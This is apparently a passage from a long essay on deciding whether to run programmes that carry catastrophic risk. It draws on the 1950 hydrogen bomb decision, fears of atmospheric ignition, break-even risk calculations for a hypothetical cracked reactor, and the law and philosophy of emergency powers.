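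McMahon saw no ethical difference between the Super and atomic bombs. He told Truman that one Super might scorch 1,000 square miles and that 143 atomic bombs might do the same. This is a strong reply to anyone who objected to the Super but accepted atomic bombs, as the committee did. His comparison also undermines premise 3, because if atomic bombs could do the same damage, the United States already had a way to deter a Soviet Super.

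In December Lee DuBridge, a physicist on the committee, worked out how much the Super would add. The area a bomb destroys grows as its energy to the power of two-thirds, so 1,000 times the energy destroys only 100 times the area. He thought thirty atomic bombs would probably do as well as one Super on any realistic target. Each Super would use material and reactor time that could have produced eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super would destroy a given area for a half to a third of the cost. He conceded that one bomb was easier to deliver than thirty, though the bombers would need about the same escort in either case.

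### Seven minutes

Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to advise him. Johnson favoured the bomb, and Acheson's view was decisive. Acheson consulted Oppenheimer and came away baffled. According to an associate, he asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, examined the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982 and found that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason to hope this would work.

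By 19 January 1950 Truman had told Acheson that he found the Joint Chiefs' paper persuasive. On 31 January the three advisers, Lilienthal reluctantly, recommended going ahead at least as far as a test. Acheson had wanted to state that any decision to produce the bombs would come later, but he dropped that statement when Johnson objected. They took the recommendation to Truman the same day.

Galison and Bernstein, citing Lilienthal's diary, say the meeting lasted seven minutes. Bundy gives the same figure and adds that Truman cut short Lilienthal's speech of regret and did not read the supporting analysis. In the best-known account, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and Truman said that in that case there was no choice. That account comes from Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson soon afterwards.

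The short meeting is weak evidence of a careless decision, since the government had been arguing for almost four months. Truman's reported question, whether the Soviets could build a Super, is more troubling because the committee had never denied that they could. He also needed to know whether they would, whether an American Super would leave the country safer if they did, and whether anything else might stop them.

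Bundy thinks Truman made the right choice on the evidence before him, but that nobody gave him the full range of options. The United States could have proposed a ban on thermonuclear tests. Such a ban would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil and would have let theoretical work continue. The Fermi–Rabi pledge was close to such a proposal. Truman received it, because the Commission's memorandum summarised it in one sentence and enclosed the committee's report. But the staff never studied it, and there is no record that anybody asked Fermi or Rabi to develop it. The advocates of the Super had therefore not established premise 3.

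Truman's decision overrode the committee, which had met again in December and kept to its position. The Joint Chiefs had disputed the committee's arguments without changing its members' minds. In March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

### York's alternative histories

York asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice and the Soviets had taken no notice. The dates and yields in the table come from his article. A megaton is the energy released by exploding a million tons of TNT.

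| Date | Test | Yield | Type of bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | American, "Mike" | 10 megatons | First Super |
| November 1952 | American, "King" | 0.5 megatons | Very large atomic bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet, "Joe 4" | A few tenths of a megaton | Partly fusion, but not a Super |
| 1 March 1954 | American, "Bravo" | 15 megatons | Super that engineers could readily adapt for aircraft |
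| November 1955 | Soviet | A few megatons | First Soviet Super |

York describes two alternative histories. In both, the United States keeps improving its atomic bombs after 1950 but does not start developing the Super, and the Soviets explode Joe 4 in August 1953, as they really did. By then the Americans have the King atomic bomb, which was probably more powerful. The Soviet test provokes an American crash programme, which has better computers than the real one had in 1950 and can use results from booster experiments. York thinks it would have produced a Super between September 1955 and April 1956.

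In what York calls the worst plausible case, the Soviets still test their Super in November 1955, at about the same time as the Americans. In the case he thinks most probable, they take until 1957 or 1958, because no American test has shown them that a much better design exists. A few months either way would have mattered little, since building a large stock of a new weapon usually takes several years. York concludes that the United States would have been safe, and that forgoing the Super offered a small chance of a much better world in which neither country built it.

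Strauss believed that if the United States had waited for a Soviet test, the Soviets would not have given it time to catch up. Bundy dismisses this and accepts York's case on technical grounds, but rejects it on political ones. He argues that any president who renounced the weapon would have suffered severe political damage if the Soviets had then seemed to break through. This explains Truman's decision well, but it does not support premise 1, because harm to a president's career is not harm to the whole community. A defender of Truman would have to add that a frightened public might have pushed his successor into something more dangerous than a hydrogen bomb programme.

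York's dates also assume that American physicists would have found the crucial design idea as quickly if they had started later. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found it while colleagues were finishing calculations for a 1951 experiment called George, which was a response to the Soviet atomic test. Someone might still have had the idea without George, but York cannot show that it would have come as soon as his dates require.

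### What the Soviets were doing

Alvarez recalled Oppenheimer saying at a lunch during the October meeting that the Soviets would build a Super if the United States did and would not if it didn't. Soviet records contradict the second half. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (Goncharov, 1996) traces Soviet theoretical work back to 1945. On 10 June 1948 the Soviet government ordered its weapons laboratory to investigate a hydrogen bomb and told the Physics Institute to set up a group to help. Andrei Sakharov, a member of that group, thought of the "Layer Cake" design that autumn, before the American debate began. The Soviets tested it in 1953.

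The same records support Smyth's worry. The orders of June 1948 followed a delivery of documents from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and was spying for the Soviets. Soviet leaders took the documents as evidence that the Americans might be making major advances with the Super, when the American effort had almost stopped. During the missile gap, the Americans would also race against a programme that barely existed.

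In *The Race Accelerates*, the next part of his history, Goncharov reports that within four days of Truman's directive a Soviet committee discussed how to advance work on the hydrogen bomb. On 26 February 1950 the Soviet government ordered theoretical, experimental and design work on building it. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Truman's announcement sped up the Soviet programme. The Soviets had just completed their first atomic bomb and might have turned to the hydrogen bomb regardless.

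Sakharov, who became a prominent dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen any American renunciation, temporary or permanent, as a trick or as stupidity, and would have hurried to exploit it. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, those leaders needed no persuading to build the bomb. Sakharov was a physicist judging how politicians thought, but he had worked on the Soviet programme, and his testimony is strong evidence against the majority's hope that an American example would restrain the Soviets. It is weaker evidence against a test ban, which would have relied on detection instead of trust.

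The rival premise is therefore half right, since the Soviets would very probably have continued. Whether American restraint would have left the United States worse off depends on how much the American programme helped them. In a 1990 article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) republished, Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argue that fallout from Mike may have revealed the secret of the Super, strong compression of the fusion fuel. They note that British scientists learned this from the debris of the Soviet test in 1955. In Goncharov's account, however, Fuchs's documents had already described a way of igniting the fuel by compressing it, and Sakharov had mentioned a related idea in January 1949. But Sakharov did not return to it for five years, by which time Mike had shown that a far more powerful bomb was possible.

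### What no alternative history can settle

York can compare test dates because physics and engineering constrain them, but nothing similar constrains guesses about how Stalin would have answered a pledge that nobody offered him. Stalin died in March 1953, and York thinks Eisenhower and Khrushchev might have agreed to limit the Super if it had come later, though he puts the chance at much less than even. Bundy objects that nobody tried to get Stalin to agree to a test ban, though he doesn't claim that Stalin would have accepted one.

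The dates also cannot show how Soviet leaders would have used a temporary monopoly. Harold Urey, a chemist who supported the Super, expected them to demand surrender. York thinks the American atomic stockpile would have been an adequate deterrent. He is more convincing than Urey on the numbers, but deterrence also depends on what frightened people believe.

No country has used a hydrogen bomb in war, but that does not settle the dispute over whether to build it. Supporters can credit the weapon with keeping the peace, while critics can say that the world took a terrible risk and was lucky. The outcome fits both views because it does not show how likely a bad one was.

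### Secret advice and the security hearing

The committee could only advise. The Commission had almost always followed its advice on technical questions, so the committee's members were used to being influential, but nobody disputed that the final decision was Truman's. The commissioners told him so and added that public discussion was necessary and desirable.

Truman wanted to decide before any public debate, so after a senator let the subject slip on television and the *Washington Post* picked it up, he barred government employees and advising scientists from speaking about it. The committee's members obeyed. Urey and other scientists who held no advisory post argued publicly for the bomb, while advocates inside the government lobbied in private. Some of the bomb's opponents also supported secrecy. The physicist Hans Bethe, for example, feared that a public row would push the Soviets into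 a race. But secrecy kept citizens from hearing the objection until after the decision. A poll taken around the time of the announcement found 73% in favour of building the bomb and 18% against, but about half of the respondents would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviets first.

At a hearing in 1954 on whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance, one of the charges was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints part of the cross-examination, in which Oppenheimer said that the committee's opposition had not been permanent. Roger Robb, the Commission's lawyer, confronted him with the sentence saying that the bomb should never be produced, and Oppenheimer admitted that this meant opposing the programme itself, not merely a crash effort.

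Robb then asked about Seaborg, the committee member who had missed the meeting. Oppenheimer had testified that he did not know Seaborg's view beforehand. Robb produced a letter of 14 October 1949 in which Seaborg told Oppenheimer that, although he deplored the prospect, he could not conclude that the country should hold back. Oppenheimer conceded that his testimony had been untrue and said he had not remembered the letter. It was reasonable to ask whether a chairman had passed on a colleague's dissent. But Oppenheimer was also accused of urging the government to delay the Mike test, partly on the grounds that the Soviets might learn from the fallout. Hirsch and Mathews think that warning was sound.

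The Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance. Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearing board, had called the charge about opposing the bomb irrelevant. But Bundy points out that Gray also required advisers on such matters to have "a genuine conviction" that the country needed "the strongest possible offensive capabilities". An adviser who must hold that conviction cannot object to a proposal for a stronger weapon.

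## How much risk of catastrophe a programme may run

Both sides in the hydrogen bomb debate argued without numbers about premise 4, that the programme's own risk is smaller than the risk it averts. The premise compares two risks, so it is easier to judge with numbers, and some are available from the cracked-reactor case.

### The break-even risk

The safety board estimates a 1 in 100 chance of a major release, which would kill 50,000 people. Running the reactor would therefore cause an average of 500 deaths, compared with 2,000 from blackouts if it shuts down. In any one winter, though, a release would either kill 50,000 people or not happen.

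The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which continuing and stopping are equally bad in expectation. Here it is 2,000 divided by 50,000, or 4%. The ministry needs to know only whether the chance of a release is above or below 4%.

Suppose the board cannot settle on 1 in 100 and says only that the chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10.

| Chance of a major release | Expected deaths if the reactor runs | Expected deaths if it shuts down | Better choice |
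|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 2,000 | Run |
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 2,000 | Run |
| 1 in 25 | 2,000 | 2,000 | Neither |
| 1 in 10 | 5,000 | 2,000 | Shut down |

The verdict changes depending on which figure in the board's range is used. A hundredfold range is plausible, since Fouchier's and his critics' estimates for laboratory infections differed by a factor of thousands, and people inside NASA disagreed almost as widely about the space shuttle.

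If the board thinks 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 are equally likely to be right, the chance of a release is their average, about 5%. At that chance the expected deaths are 2,525, so the reactor should shut down. Almost all of the average comes from the higher estimate, so a ministry that splits the difference by eye, at 1 in 100 for example, will tend to run too much risk.

The 4% also depends on the premises that a shutdown would certainly kill 2,000 people and that running the reactor would save them all. If imported electricity could save 1,800 of them, a shutdown would cost 200 lives and the break-even risk would fall to 0.4%, which is below the board's original estimate of 1 in 100. So if a minister exaggerates the lack of alternatives, her limit on acceptable risk will be too high.

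*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how the public should assess large risks, argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but that people have to use them anyway when doing nothing is just another option. Even if all the figures above are guesses, the ministry has to choose, because winter will come whether or not it trusts the board's arithmetic. It can at least work out how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision, which for an estimate of 1 in 100 is a factor of four.

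### Two catastrophes at once

Shutting the reactor down removes the danger of a release. Stopping one country's weapons programme may not remove the danger of that weapon, because a rival may build it. Continuing may not remove the danger from the rival either. A fair comparison therefore needs four probabilities and two losses:

- *c* is the chance of the technological catastrophe if we continue, and *c*′ is the chance if we stop.
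- *r* is the chance of the feared outcome, such as a rival's victory, if we stop, and *r*′ is the chance if we continue.
- *L*c is how bad the technological catastrophe would be, and *L*r is how bad the feared outcome would be.

Those in charge should continue only if

(*c* − *c*′) · *L*c < (*r* − *r*′) · *L*r

The left side is the expected harm the programme adds, and the right side is the expected harm it prevents. In the reactor case, *c* is 0.01, *c*′ is 0, *r* is 1 and *r*′ is 0, so the left side is 500 and the right side is 2,000.

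Suppose a government believes that a hostile rival has a 30% chance of dominating the world if the government stops its programme, and a 20% chance if it continues. The table shows how much risk of a technological catastrophe the government could accept under various assumptions.

| Assumptions | Continue only if *c* is below |
|---|---|
| *c*′ = 0, *r* = 0.30, *r*′ = 0.20, equal losses | 0.10 |
| The same, but the feared outcome is a tenth as bad as the catastrophe | 0.01 |
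| The same as the first row, but *c*′ = 0.08 | 0.18 |
| The same as the first row, but *r*′ = 0.29 | 0.01 |

The rival premise affects the acceptable risk because it determines how much the programme reduces the chance of the feared outcome. If continuing cuts that chance by one percentage point instead of ten, the acceptable risk falls by a factor of ten. If continuing provokes the rival so that *r*′ is as high as *r*, the right side is zero and no added risk is acceptable. Smyth had this kind of worry about the hydrogen bomb.

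The rival premise also determines *c*′, the chance that somebody else causes the catastrophe after we stop. With *c*′ at 0.08, the limit on *c* rises to 0.18, but *c* counts a catastrophe from any source. If the rival carries on and its 8% risk is independent of ours, our programme can carry a risk of only about 11% before the total reaches 18%. Our programme could run the whole 18% risk only if it made the rival abandon its own.

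The loss ratio, which is how bad foreign domination would be relative to everyone's death, matters just as much, and no intelligence agency can estimate it. Two ministers who agree on every forecast could still differ tenfold on the acceptable risk, because one thinks domination is as bad as everyone's death and the other thinks it is a tenth as bad. Foreign domination might end after a generation, and the people living under it would still have lives of some value. A minister who describes both outcomes as the end of everything her country values is treating them as equally bad without giving a reason.

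### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to consider a catastrophe that would have killed everyone. In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered perhaps eight theorists at Berkeley. They were discussing whether the heat of an atomic bomb could ignite deuterium when Teller asked what that heat would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei might collide and fuse, releasing energy that would make more nuclei fuse, until the reaction had spread through the whole atmosphere. The hydrogen in the oceans raised a similar fear.

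Bethe told the science journalist John Horgan, in an interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that Oppenheimer thought it a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller was very quickly convinced, as was Oppenheimer when he came back. Teller later gave the problem to another physicist, Emil Konopinski, to study more thoroughly at Los Alamos.

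Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote a report in August 1946, a year after the first test, on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They deliberately overestimated the danger wherever their knowledge was uncertain. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse far more readily than anyone expected, and that each fusion would release as much energy as possible. They then compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the losses always exceed the gains, so a chain reaction would die out. The margin narrowed to a factor of about 1.6 at extreme temperatures, which only bombs much larger than any under consideration could produce.

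Bethe (1946) argued publicly, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that atomic bombs would not ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. A bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million, and even there the relevant reactions take millions of years. A star stays hot because its radiation escapes slowly, whereas a small volume of hot air or water loses its energy almost at once. Bethe judged existing bombs "safe by enormous margins", but he wanted a detailed check before any test of an improved design. He thought nuclear war was an immeasurably greater danger.

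### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, she reported that he would let the project proceed only if the calculated chance of igniting the planet was below three in a million, and that the calculation came out slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

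In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. He found no probability estimate in the 1946 report, nor anything from which to derive one. In 2000 he asked Bethe about the figure. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had earlier written that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. He also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations.

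Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably did give the three-in-a-million figure. As far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected Buck's account, although it portrayed him as having gambled with the future of humanity. If Kent is right, the figure is good evidence of how much risk Compton would have accepted, though it is worthless as an estimate of the risk itself. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to about 7,000 expected deaths.

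Buck also quoted Compton as saying, "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The rule for two catastrophes shows how extreme this judgement about the loss ratio is. If the bomb would have reduced the chance of a Nazi victory by ten percentage points, a limit of three in a million implies that Compton thought the end of humanity about 33,000 times worse than Nazi rule. If the reduction would have been only one point, the ratio is about 3,300. Germany had surrendered by the time of the test, so the bomb could no longer reduce that chance.

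If a nuclear test could have ignited the atmosphere, stopping the American test would not have removed the danger. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that a secret German test could have started the same fire, so *c*′ would not have been zero. This would have given the Americans a strong reason to warn the Germans, who would also have wanted to avoid the fire, but no reason to continue, since testing before Germany did would not have made the atmosphere safer.

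### When the safety argument may be wrong

Bethe was certain, and he had good reasons. But a safety argument gives the chance of disaster only on the assumption that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to take account of the possibility that it isn't. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) · P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) · P(not *A*)

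Suppose an expert report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it did. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000, or one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's estimate and accounts for almost all of the total risk.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not too pessimistic. Ord and his co-authors cite a model which suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Studies of hospital drug charts imply dosing errors in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on the calculation. Arguments with more steps are also more likely to contain a mistake. A study of the risk from a collider at Brookhaven in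 New York needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

American weapon designers made a serious mistake of this kind in 1954. They expected the Bravo test to yield about 5 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would contribute nothing, but it supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Ord points out that the designers had studied this calculation for longer than their predecessors had studied atmospheric ignition, and knew more about fusion.

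The comparison is only partly fair. The Bravo designers were trying to predict a yield accurately, so any missing reaction would make the prediction wrong. The 1946 report tried to set an upper limit by exaggerating every danger, and that method can still reach the right conclusion after several mistakes. But its writers did worry about omissions. They admitted that fire might spread in some more complicated way than they had analysed, and they thought the subject needed more work.

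The least well-supported number in the corrected calculation is the risk that remains if the argument is flawed, because nobody can estimate it by counting cases. In the example, changing that risk from one in 1,000 to one in a million reduces the total to about two in a billion. A defender of the first atomic test could argue that this risk should be very low for ignition. A mistake in Konopinski's sums would not have changed what Bethe said about stars, and physicists soon found that even pure deuterium was hard to ignite.

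The best remedy Ord and colleagues propose is to use several independent arguments, because a flaw in one doesn't undermine the others unless they share an assumption. They praise the main study of whether black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. The study gives three arguments. First, any such black holes would evaporate. Second, if they didn't, they would be unable to shed their electric charge, and charged black holes from cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. Third, if that were also wrong, the survival of dense stars would show that the holes grow too slowly to matter.

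Even so, Ord and his colleagues thought the collider needed further study. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from it, the chance of destroying a world of 6.5 billion people must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody could simply assume it was that low. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote the black-hole study, cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low, however sound the physics.

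The correction matters much less when the first estimate is high. If there is a 10% chance that the reactor board's estimate of 1 in 100 rests on a mistake, and the true risk in that case is 1 in 10, the overall risk rises to 1.9%, or 950 expected deaths, which is still well below 2,000. The correction is most useful against the small, precise figures that defenders of a programme tend to offer, such as Fouchier's estimate of one in a million for his laboratory.

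Those in charge of a dangerous programme have a reason to keep their overseers. The wartime physicists worked in secret, without outside reviewers, and their country stood to gain from the bomb. Ord suggests they could have appointed one group to make the strongest case against proceeding and another to study the problem independently. A ministry that ignores its safety board and relies on its own engineers gives up this kind of check when it needs it most.

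### Losses that nobody can undo

Critics of expected-value reasoning object that it treats reversible and irreversible losses alike. The ministry can restart a reactor it shut down by mistake, but it cannot return escaped radioactive material to the reactor vessel.

A defender can include this difference in the calculation by adding the option to wait, which the original comparison wrongly left out. Suppose a one-week inspection would reveal whether the chance of a release is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10, and the board thinks both equally likely. Suppose also that the winter lasts 20 weeks and each week without the reactor leads to about 100 deaths. If the inspection shows the chance is 1 in 1,000, the ministry restarts the reactor and expects 150 deaths in all. If it shows the chance is 1 in 10, the ministry keeps the reactor shut and expects 2,000. The average is 1,075 deaths, far fewer than expected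 from shutting down for the whole winter or running without an inspection.

Waiting also causes irreversible harm. The hundred deaths in that week cannot be undone, and a country that loses a race may not get another chance. Irreversibility is therefore a reason for caution about both continuing and waiting, and it supports the programme's critics only when a delay would preserve more choices than it removes.

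Extinction is harder to include in the calculation because it also prevents every later life. Kent makes a rough calculation in which ten billion people at a time live for a hundred years each, and humanity lasts another billion years. Destroying the Earth would then end or prevent 10¹⁷ lives, about ten million times the number of people now alive. Anyone who accepts this figure must lower the acceptable risk by the same factor. Kent admits that it is controversial to count people who will never exist as victims. He suggests asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone, if the survivors could rebuild. People who answer no will not accept the figure of 10¹⁷.

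### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If a large enough loss can outweigh any improbability, anyone can block any activity by imagining a terrible enough result. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A programme's defenders can use the same reasoning to claim that even a minute chance of eternal tyranny justifies almost any risk.

The dispute over the Brookhaven collider shows why people disagree about such cases. Some physicists wondered whether it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into a different kind of matter. One group calculated that the risk over ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and called this a safe and stringent limit. Kent multiplied that limit by the world's six billion people and got 120 expected deaths. The leader of a panel that advised CERN, the European physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd".

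Kent replies that the government would never have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad. Many people would resist the second claim, since the gamble would most likely kill nobody. But rejecting it also has a drawback, because small risks add up.

Kent adds that the physicists had calculated an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. The true risk could be zero, and it is zero if current theory is right. He objects that they presented the limit alone as sufficient reassurance. Other theoretical arguments for safety might still have been enough.

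Ord and colleagues have another reply to the charge that their reasoning would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, holding on to it seems just as likely to, so the two remote possibilities cancel out. A hazard deserves attention when somebody can describe how it would happen, as Teller could with nitrogen, and a necessity argument should have to meet the same condition. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that this charge does not apply to AI, because the probabilities of disaster people claim for it are far from tiny.

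Some people accept the arithmetic for small losses but think that one disaster killing 50,000 is worse than 50,000 separate deaths, because it also destroys towns and hospitals. Kent cites a standard principle that many deaths together are at least as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. If the ministry counted each death in a release twice, the same method would give a break-even risk of 2% instead of 4%.

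### Who bears the risk

Adding up deaths ignores who dies. Suppose the country's ten million people share the danger from blackouts equally, so that each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying if the reactor shuts down. Suppose also that all 50,000 deaths from a release would occur among half a million people who live downwind. If the reactor runs, each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Running it saves 1,500 lives in expectation, but it makes the winter five times as dangerous for the people downwind and safer for almost everyone else.

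Regulators already forbid some trade-offs of this kind. According to Kent, British policy on nuclear waste sites set a yearly risk limit of 1 in 100,000 for the most exposed group, which might contain only a few people. A large benefit to the rest of the country does not justify exceeding such a limit. The people downwind of the reactor would face a risk a hundred times that limit.

A defender of the ministry can answer that blackouts also harm some people much more than others. If nearly all the 2,000 deaths would be among 20,000 people who depend on electrical medical equipment at home, each of them has about a 1 in 10 chance of dying if the reactor shuts down. A strict limit on individual risk would then forbid both running the reactor and shutting it down. The ministry would have to weigh one exposed group against another, and expected deaths would be relevant again.

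It could also make both risks fairer before choosing, by moving patients to hospitals with generators or moving the people who live nearest the reactor. These measures would change the expected number of deaths as well as who bears the risk. If generators saved three-quarters of the patients, a shutdown would kill about 500 people, as many as running the reactor would at the board's original estimate. Compensation after a release would reach only the survivors, which is one reason to ask the people downwind for their consent beforehand.

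## Who may decide for everyone

In 1884 the yacht *Mignonette* sank in a storm on its way from England to Australia, leaving three men and a 17-year-old boy in an open boat. After many days with little food or water, the captain, Thomas Dudley, killed the boy, Richard Parker. Edwin Stephens had agreed to the killing, but nobody had consulted Parker. The survivors lived on Parker's body. According to PastPaperHero's *Regina v. Dudley & Stephens*, the third man, Brooks, objected to the killing and had refused to draw lots.

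At their trial for murder, Dudley and Stephens pleaded necessity. The jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten Parker, and that he was likely to have died first because he was weaker. Five judges nevertheless held that the killing was murder in the England and Wales High Court's *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*. They noted that a ship might have come the next day, or never, and that either way the killing would have achieved nothing.

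Lord Coleridge, who delivered the judgment, also asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" If the plea succeeded, the person who stood to gain from the killing would decide whether it was necessary. Such a person has reason to exaggerate the danger and to give up early on alternatives. He can also choose the victim, and the men had chosen the youngest and weakest. Another judge added that the same reasoning would have let the survivors go on killing each other until only one was left. Drawing lots would have been a fairer way to choose a victim but would not have shown that anyone had to die.

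An energy minister who wants to run the cracked reactor could say that she is trying to save other people's lives, not her own. The judges excluded war and service to the Crown from their reasoning, so their ruling does not directly cover her. But neither she nor the safety board is disinterested. Voters will blame her for blackouts, whereas there is a 99% chance that there will be no major release to blame her for. The board has the opposite bias, since people will blame it for a release but probably not for deaths from cold.

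### Acting without a rule

Governments have a better claim to decide than castaways do, because somebody has to act when a danger arises that lawmakers did not foresee. In *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke used the word "prerogative" for a ruler's power to act for the public good where no law applies, and sometimes even against the law. He argued that rulers need this power because legislatures are not always in session and are too large and slow for some decisions. His example is pulling down an innocent man's house when the one next to it is on fire.

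Locke's reasons for this power also limit it, since he lets the executive use its discretion only until the legislature can conveniently meet. If inspectors found the crack on the coldest night of the year, with parliament in recess, his argument might justify running the reactor for a few days, but it would not justify running it until spring. His argument is also weaker when lawmakers foresaw the danger, and here the country had appointed a board to deal with unsafe reactors.

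Locke also worried about precedent. He repeats a saying that the reigns of good princes were the most dangerous to their people's liberties, because worse princes later claimed the same powers as a right. A minister who overrides the board and turns out to be right makes it easier for a careless successor to do the same. Locke thought it would usually be obvious whether a ruler was using prerogative for the public good. If it wasn't, he saw "no judge on earth" between ruler and people. The people could only appeal to heaven, by which he meant resistance, and that is little help to those who live near a reactor and need an answer this winter.

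Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who supported the Nazis after 1933, argued that legal rules work only in normal conditions and that nobody can know in advance what an emergency will require (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Carl Schmitt*, 2010). He thought the law could at best name the person who decides. He concluded that whoever is able to suspend the law in an emergency is the sovereign, whether or not the constitution says so.

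If Schmitt were right, the safety board would have power only as long as the minister allowed it. The standard reply is that law can allocate authority even when it cannot specify what to do. A constitution can set out who may declare an emergency, for how long and with what powers. The encyclopedia adds that many western democracies clearly have legal systems even though nobody in them seems able to suspend the law altogether. *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* argues that even the most extreme constitutional emergency powers never leave a state entirely subject to one person's will. Schmitt's position is also dangerous, because someone with unlimited power to decide when there is an emergency can call anything an emergency.

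The Roman Republic gave one man exceptional powers without making him sovereign in Schmitt's sense. Van den Berge, in *Roman Dictatorship*, counts 88 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC. No other magistrate could veto a dictator, but Machiavelli thought a true dictator served for a limited time and could not take authority away from the senate or the people. On this model, parliament might let the minister run the reactor for a month but not dismiss the board.

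But written limits may not be enough. Van den Berge argues that the restraints on Roman dictators were mostly informal. Sulla revived the office after a gap of 120 years and used it against his personal enemies, and Julius Caesar later became dictator for life.

### Deliberating before the emergency

Elaine Scarry, a social theorist at Harvard, argues in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) that there is time for democracy in emergencies. She says people should deliberate in advance and build the results into laws and procedures that let them act quickly. She told David Johnson of the *Boston Review* that surgeons stay calm in a crisis because they have already rehearsed nearly everything they need to do. Communities in Saskatchewan have mutual aid contracts that specify who will bring which tools to a fire or flood.

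Ordinary legal procedure can also move faster than its critics assume. *Three Models of Emergency Politics* (Honig, 2014) describes the American "Red Scare" of 1919 and 1920, when federal agents responded to a series of bombings by rounding up between five and ten thousand foreigners for deportation. Louis Post, the assistant secretary of labor, took control of the cases and demanded proper evidence in each. In three months he and two assistants freed at least two thousand people. This is one case, and it depended on an official who knew the law well and was willing to use it.

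Under Scarry's approach, parliament would have decided before the winter what to do if a reactor failed an inspection during a shortage. It could have settled which factories would lose power first, which patients would move to hospitals with generators, and how much risk of a radioactive release the country would accept. A new virus or weapon is harder to plan for. Honig contrasts Scarry's emphasis on preparation with the approach of the AIDS activists of the 1980s, who faced a crisis nobody had expected and valued spontaneity and risk.

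Some decisions also seem too fast for a public vote. According to Ablow's summary in *Interview with Elaine Scarry*, Scarry argues in her book *Thermonuclear Monarchy* that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy because the population cannot consent to their use. A defender of nuclear deterrence could reply that voters can approve the rules for using the weapons and elect the person who applies them, but the public would have to know the rules.

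Deliberation does not protect a minority either. If the country's ten million people voted on whether to run the reactor, the half a million who live downwind could lose by 19 to 1.

### What the experts can settle

Leaving the decision to the safety board makes sense if its members are more likely to be right. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem that shows how a group can be right more often than its individual members. If 11 engineers each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right about 92% of the time. Engineers who learned from the same textbooks and use the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so a real board would be right less often.

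The theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer, such as whether the vessel will last until spring. It doesn't apply to what chance of a release is acceptable, which is a value judgement.

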